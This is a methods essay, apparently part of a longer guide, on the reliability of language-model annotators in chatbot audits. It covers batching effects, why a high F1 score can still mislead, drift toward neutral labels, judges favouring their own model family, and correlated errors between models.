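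Seemingly minor choices of procedure can greatly affect the results. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label 300 Nepali YouTube comments about migration. The three models barely agreed (kappa 0.17) when they received 20 to 50 comments at a time, pasted into chat windows. Kappa rose to 0.72 when they received comments one at a time through an API. The output format and default settings also differed between the two setups, so batching may not explain the whole difference.

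A model also has only the written codebook, while human coders learn unwritten conventions from one another. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) mentions a codebook on how politicians claim credit for European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but outsiders using the published text reached about 0.43.

Tai and Li therefore sort disagreements between model and human labels by cause. The model may have broken a clear rule, the rule may be unclear, the human label may be wrong, or the definition may lack a rule that the case needs. They read five to ten texts for each common error and rewrite the codebook only if the same flaw appears in most of them. Then they test the new wording on fresh texts.

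They also replace category names such as "implicit correction" with codes such as "L001" and leave the definitions unchanged. If many of the model's labels change, the model was relying on the usual meaning of the names instead of the auditor's definitions.

### What an auditor gives up

When a word list causes a false alarm, anyone can find the entry responsible. A language model can generate a reason for its label, but that reason may not be what produced the label, so Tai and Li treat such explanations only as supplementary evidence.

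Features of a text that are irrelevant to the codebook can also influence its label. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for 12 such influences on models that grade answers, including length, citations, a confident tone, and hints of the writer's gender or race. Chatbots' answers differ in length and confidence, so an auditor comparing them should check whether these features alone can shift the labels.

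A commercial model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and its developer can change or withdraw it. Then nobody can rerun the audit, and a trend over several months may reflect a change in the annotator rather than in the audited model.

An auditor can keep the annotator's version fixed by downloading an open-weight model and saving the file. This needn't reduce accuracy much, as the title of *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) suggests, and Nakamura and colleagues also found that open-weight and commercial models performed comparably. The auditor should archive the prompt, settings and raw output along with the model.

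### How often the annotator changes the conclusion

Baumann and colleagues measured how often model labels lead to a different conclusion from human labels. They took 37 labelling tasks from published studies and 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human labels and with labels from 18 models, using several prompts per task.

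The best model, GPT-4o, reached the wrong conclusion in 31 percent of cases, and the smallest models did so in about 50 percent. Random labels would have been wrong in 53 percent. The figure for GPT-4o is the average of two error rates:

| According to the human labels | What GPT-4o's labels showed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | A significant difference | 26% |
| A significant difference | No significant difference | 32% |
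| A significant difference | A significant difference in the opposite direction | 4% |

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts an error, although the two results are nearly the same. But errors were also common far from the significance threshold. The team had already removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so ambiguous texts can't explain the errors.

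The study also shows how easily a researcher could cheat by trying many annotators and reporting only one. For 94 percent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70 percent. But the full set had at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, and 90 independent tests with the usual 5 percent false-positive rate would produce at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. The 94 percent figure is therefore better evidence of the risk of selective reporting than of how bad the annotators are.

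Prompt design accounted for less than 1 percent of the explained variation, but the analysis considered only how detailed the prompt was and whether it included examples. Small changes in wording could still alter the labels substantially. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier. Among the larger ones, the error rate fell only slowly with size, from 37 percent for Llama with 8 billion parameters to 32 percent with 70 billion.

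### Why the highest F1 is not enough

The usual safeguard is to try several models and prompts on a labelled sample and keep the combination with the highest F1. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) tests this approach by using four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, with five prompts to label 2,459 YouTube replies to news videos for qualities such as rationality.

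Most combinations matched the human labels on rationality about 85 percent of the time, but they differed in how many replies they labeled rational. The human labels showed no significant link between rationality and whether a video was satire. The labels from every combination showed a positive link, and most differed significantly from the human result. Across all the qualities studied, combinations with higher F1 scores didn't have smaller errors in the estimated link with satire, and for rationality they had larger ones.

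This can happen because F1 counts errors without regard to where they fall. Suppose that two chatbots write 500 headlines each and both leave 100 uncorrected. Neither annotator raises false alarms:

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses for chatbot X | 30 | 25 |
| Misses for chatbot Y | 0 | 25 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Measured rate for X | 14% | 15% |
| Measured rate for Y | 20% | 15% |

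Annotator A has the better F1, but its labels create a six-point gap between two equally good chatbots. An auditor should therefore also calculate the result the audit will report, such as the gap between two chatbots, once from the human labels and once from the model labels on the same sample.

### Drift towards neutral

Errors that all point the same way are especially harmful in political audits. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models from 2023 and 2024 label 280 tweets about abortion as for, against or neither. Human annotators had labelled 67.5 percent of the tweets "against". These are the models' figures under a plain prompt and under one that allowed brief reasoning first:

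| Model | Plain prompt | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 29.6% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43.9% | 40.7% |

The models labelled most of the opposing tweets they missed as "neither". A prompt that stressed safety and fairness made this worse for Mistral, lowering its figure to 37.1 percent. Kotte links the drift to training that rewards socially acceptable answers. Another possible cause is that many tweets only imply a position, and a cautious reader will label those "neither". In either case, an audit using such an annotator would make partisan chatbots look balanced.

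Misses and false alarms can also cancel out. Zephyr labelled 43.0 percent of tweets hateful, the same share as the human annotators, although it missed 31.6 percent of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9 percent of the others.

The newer models in *NepPlural* drifted toward neutral much less. They could mark a comment as expressing no stance on migration, and they wrongly did so for 4.9 percent (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 15.8 percent (GPT-5.2) of comments that did express one. The texts and labels differ from Kotte's, so this doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk. An auditor can check for this drift by counting, separately for left and right, how often the model labels a text "neutral" when people see a side.

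### How the models of 2026 compare with people

Nakamura and colleagues provide the strongest case for using models instead of human coders. They took one labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and had three doctoral students and 13 models label the same 100 texts per task. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the newest of them.

| Average alpha | Among the three people | Between models and people |
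|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The last column leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B. The other models agreed with the students about as much as the students agreed with one another. A clearer codebook helped both the students and the models. For one task, it raised agreement among the students from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level.

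However, the human standard was low. The students were the paper's three authors, who deliberately skipped training and discussion so that they would have no more information than the models. On the "emotive rhetoric" task, they agreed with each other slightly less than chance would predict, so matching them on that task means very little. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to apply. The results support using a good model instead of an untrained coder, but don't show that it can replace a trained team.

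Muthukumarana and colleagues reported a much less favourable result in late 2026. They had reviewers compare 50 pairs of bedtime stories for sons and daughters, and gave the same pairs to a model they call "GPT Astra-6", apparently OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model's weighted kappa with the reviewers' median scores was between 0.184 and 0.359, although the reviewers agreed well with one another.

Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily, but it also penalises a judge who merely uses the scale differently. Suppose the human scores are spread evenly over 2, 3 and 4, and the model always scores one point higher. It puts the stories in the same order as the humans do, yet its weighted kappa is 0.18. The published figures therefore don't show whether the model misjudged the stories or scored them consistently higher or lower than the humans did. They also don't show whether the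 model did better than the word lists, because the team compared those with the human scores by rank correlation.

Other studies suggest that models do better with yes/no questions than with fine gradations. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) found that models could approximate human yes/no judgments of political position, but that they agreed with people on how to rank arguments far less than people agreed with one another. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model judging corrections used only three of the five labels, and the researchers replaced it with a person. An auditor can often avoid the problem by splitting a scale into yes/no questions.

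### Judging the outputs of its own family

In an audit of a chatbot, the annotator may come from the same company as the model it is judging, a problem that audits of newspapers don't have. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, all from 2024) choose the better of two answers. No model judged its own answers.

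To test whether judges favor answers from their own model family, one study compared how much support the same answers got from different judges. A Qwen judge's preference for Qwen answers alone wouldn't show bias, because those answers may be better. Gemma's answers got 54.3 percent support from Gemma judges and 45.9 percent from the others, a difference of 8.4 percentage points. All four families favored their own answers, Llama the least, at 3.4 points. An even larger problem was that 55 percent of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places.

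Newer models show less of this bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model families. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on sets of story elements that the models had selected. The models didn't favour their own selections overall after the team controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets.

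But telling a model that a selection was its own, whether or not this was true, raised the score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale compared with telling it that another language model had made the selection. Auditors should therefore remove model names from outputs, including any a chatbot uses for itself. The style may still be familiar to the annotating model. Chae and colleagues excluded this factor by design, but it may partly explain Awuni and colleagues' result.

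These experiments concern preferences, while an auditor mostly needs classifications. A model that writes "Springfield controversy", a phrase that does not correct the rumour it refers to, may also fail to flag that problem when labelling text, and hiding the author's name would not prevent this.

The simplest precaution is to use an annotator from a model family outside the audit. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of answers about national identity, instead used GPT-4o mini to code answers from ten other models and a Gemini model to code GPT-4o mini's answers. No model coded its own answers, but GPT-4o mini's score came from a different annotator, which may have been stricter or more lenient than the one used for the other models. The same annotator should label the answers of every model in a comparison.

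### Can two models replace human labels?

Some researchers have two models label the same texts and treat agreement between them as evidence that the labels are right. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Here are three pairs of models giving yes/no labels, each of them right 90 percent of the time:

| Errors | Agreement | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 82% | 1% |
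| Half of them shared | 90% | 5% |
| All shared | 100% | 10% |

All of the models are equally accurate, but the pair with the most shared errors has the highest agreement.

In *NepPlural*, models given one comment at a time agreed with one another more than three native speakers did (0.72 compared with 0.55), but their average F1 against the human labels was only about 0.50. The prompt required a stance for every comment, although the speakers judged that 39 percent expressed none. Adding a "no stance" option raised F1 to between 0.67 and 0.75, while agreement between the models fell slightly. The error came from the shared prompt, so adding a fourth model with the same prompt wouldn't have exposed it.

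Stolwijk and colleagues also found shared errors. All 20 of their combinations matched the human label on about 20 percent of replies, whereas 20 annotators with 85 percent accuracy and unrelated errors would all do so on only 4 percent. Easy replies explain part of this difference, but on the other replies the combinations still agreed with one another more than with the human coders. This is less surprising given that the 20 combinations used only four models. However, *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) warns that errors can be correlated even across companies and model designs.

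Agreement can also be high mostly because many answers clearly lack the feature being measured. In *Same question, different history*, the two annotator models agreed on 97 percent of 62,096 answers, with a kappa of 0.60. The feature appeared in only about 5 percent of answers, so these figures imply that when at least one model flagged an answer, both did roughly half the time.

Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided their human coders, and they suggest sending the texts on which models disagree to people. Reviewing these texts is a good way to find gaps in a codebook. An auditor can't estimate the error rate from them alone, because models can also agree on a wrong label, so the auditor still needs to check a random sample of the texts on which they agree.

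### Dividing the work

The argument for replacing word lists with a language model is strongest when the construct depends on what a sentence means. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) says that subject-specific dictionaries are easy to interpret and valid in their own domain, but that a fixed list can't easily capture the many ways people express polarization. Chen (2026) makes a similar argument about certainty. A tested model annotator is usually better than a word list for deciding whether a headline corrects a rumour.

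A word list is still better than a model for questions about words. A list identifies exactly which headlines contain "Haitian", so a model can at best match it. A list is also a better check on a model than a second model is, because the list's mistakes have different causes from the model's. The headlines on which the list and the model disagree are good ones to read first.

For an audit like the headline study, a sensible division would be:

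| Task | First choice | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Count the terms used for a group | Word list | Look for missing terms |
| Decide whether a headline corrects the claim | Model annotator | Label a random sample from each audited model |
| Find near-duplicates and unusual answers | Embeddings | Read what turns up, plus some ordinary answers |
| Compare the slant of two headlines | People | Judge the pairs, and use a model only if it passes a test on them |
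| Define the categories and settle hard cases | People | Include members of the group concerned |

An audit that will run for years could instead use a small classifier trained for the task. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a classifier with 110 million parameters outperformed DeepSeek V3.2, which is about 6,200 times larger. Such a classifier takes little computing power to run and is easy to archive, but training one can take thousands of labelled examples, and it will need new ones when the subject changes.

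A model annotator and its prompt need one set of labels for design and another for testing, just as a word list does. Repeating the audit with a second annotator from a different model family will show whether the ranking depends on the choice of annotator. If the budget covers only the second annotator or a few hundred more human labels, the labels are more useful because they can reveal an error that both annotators share.
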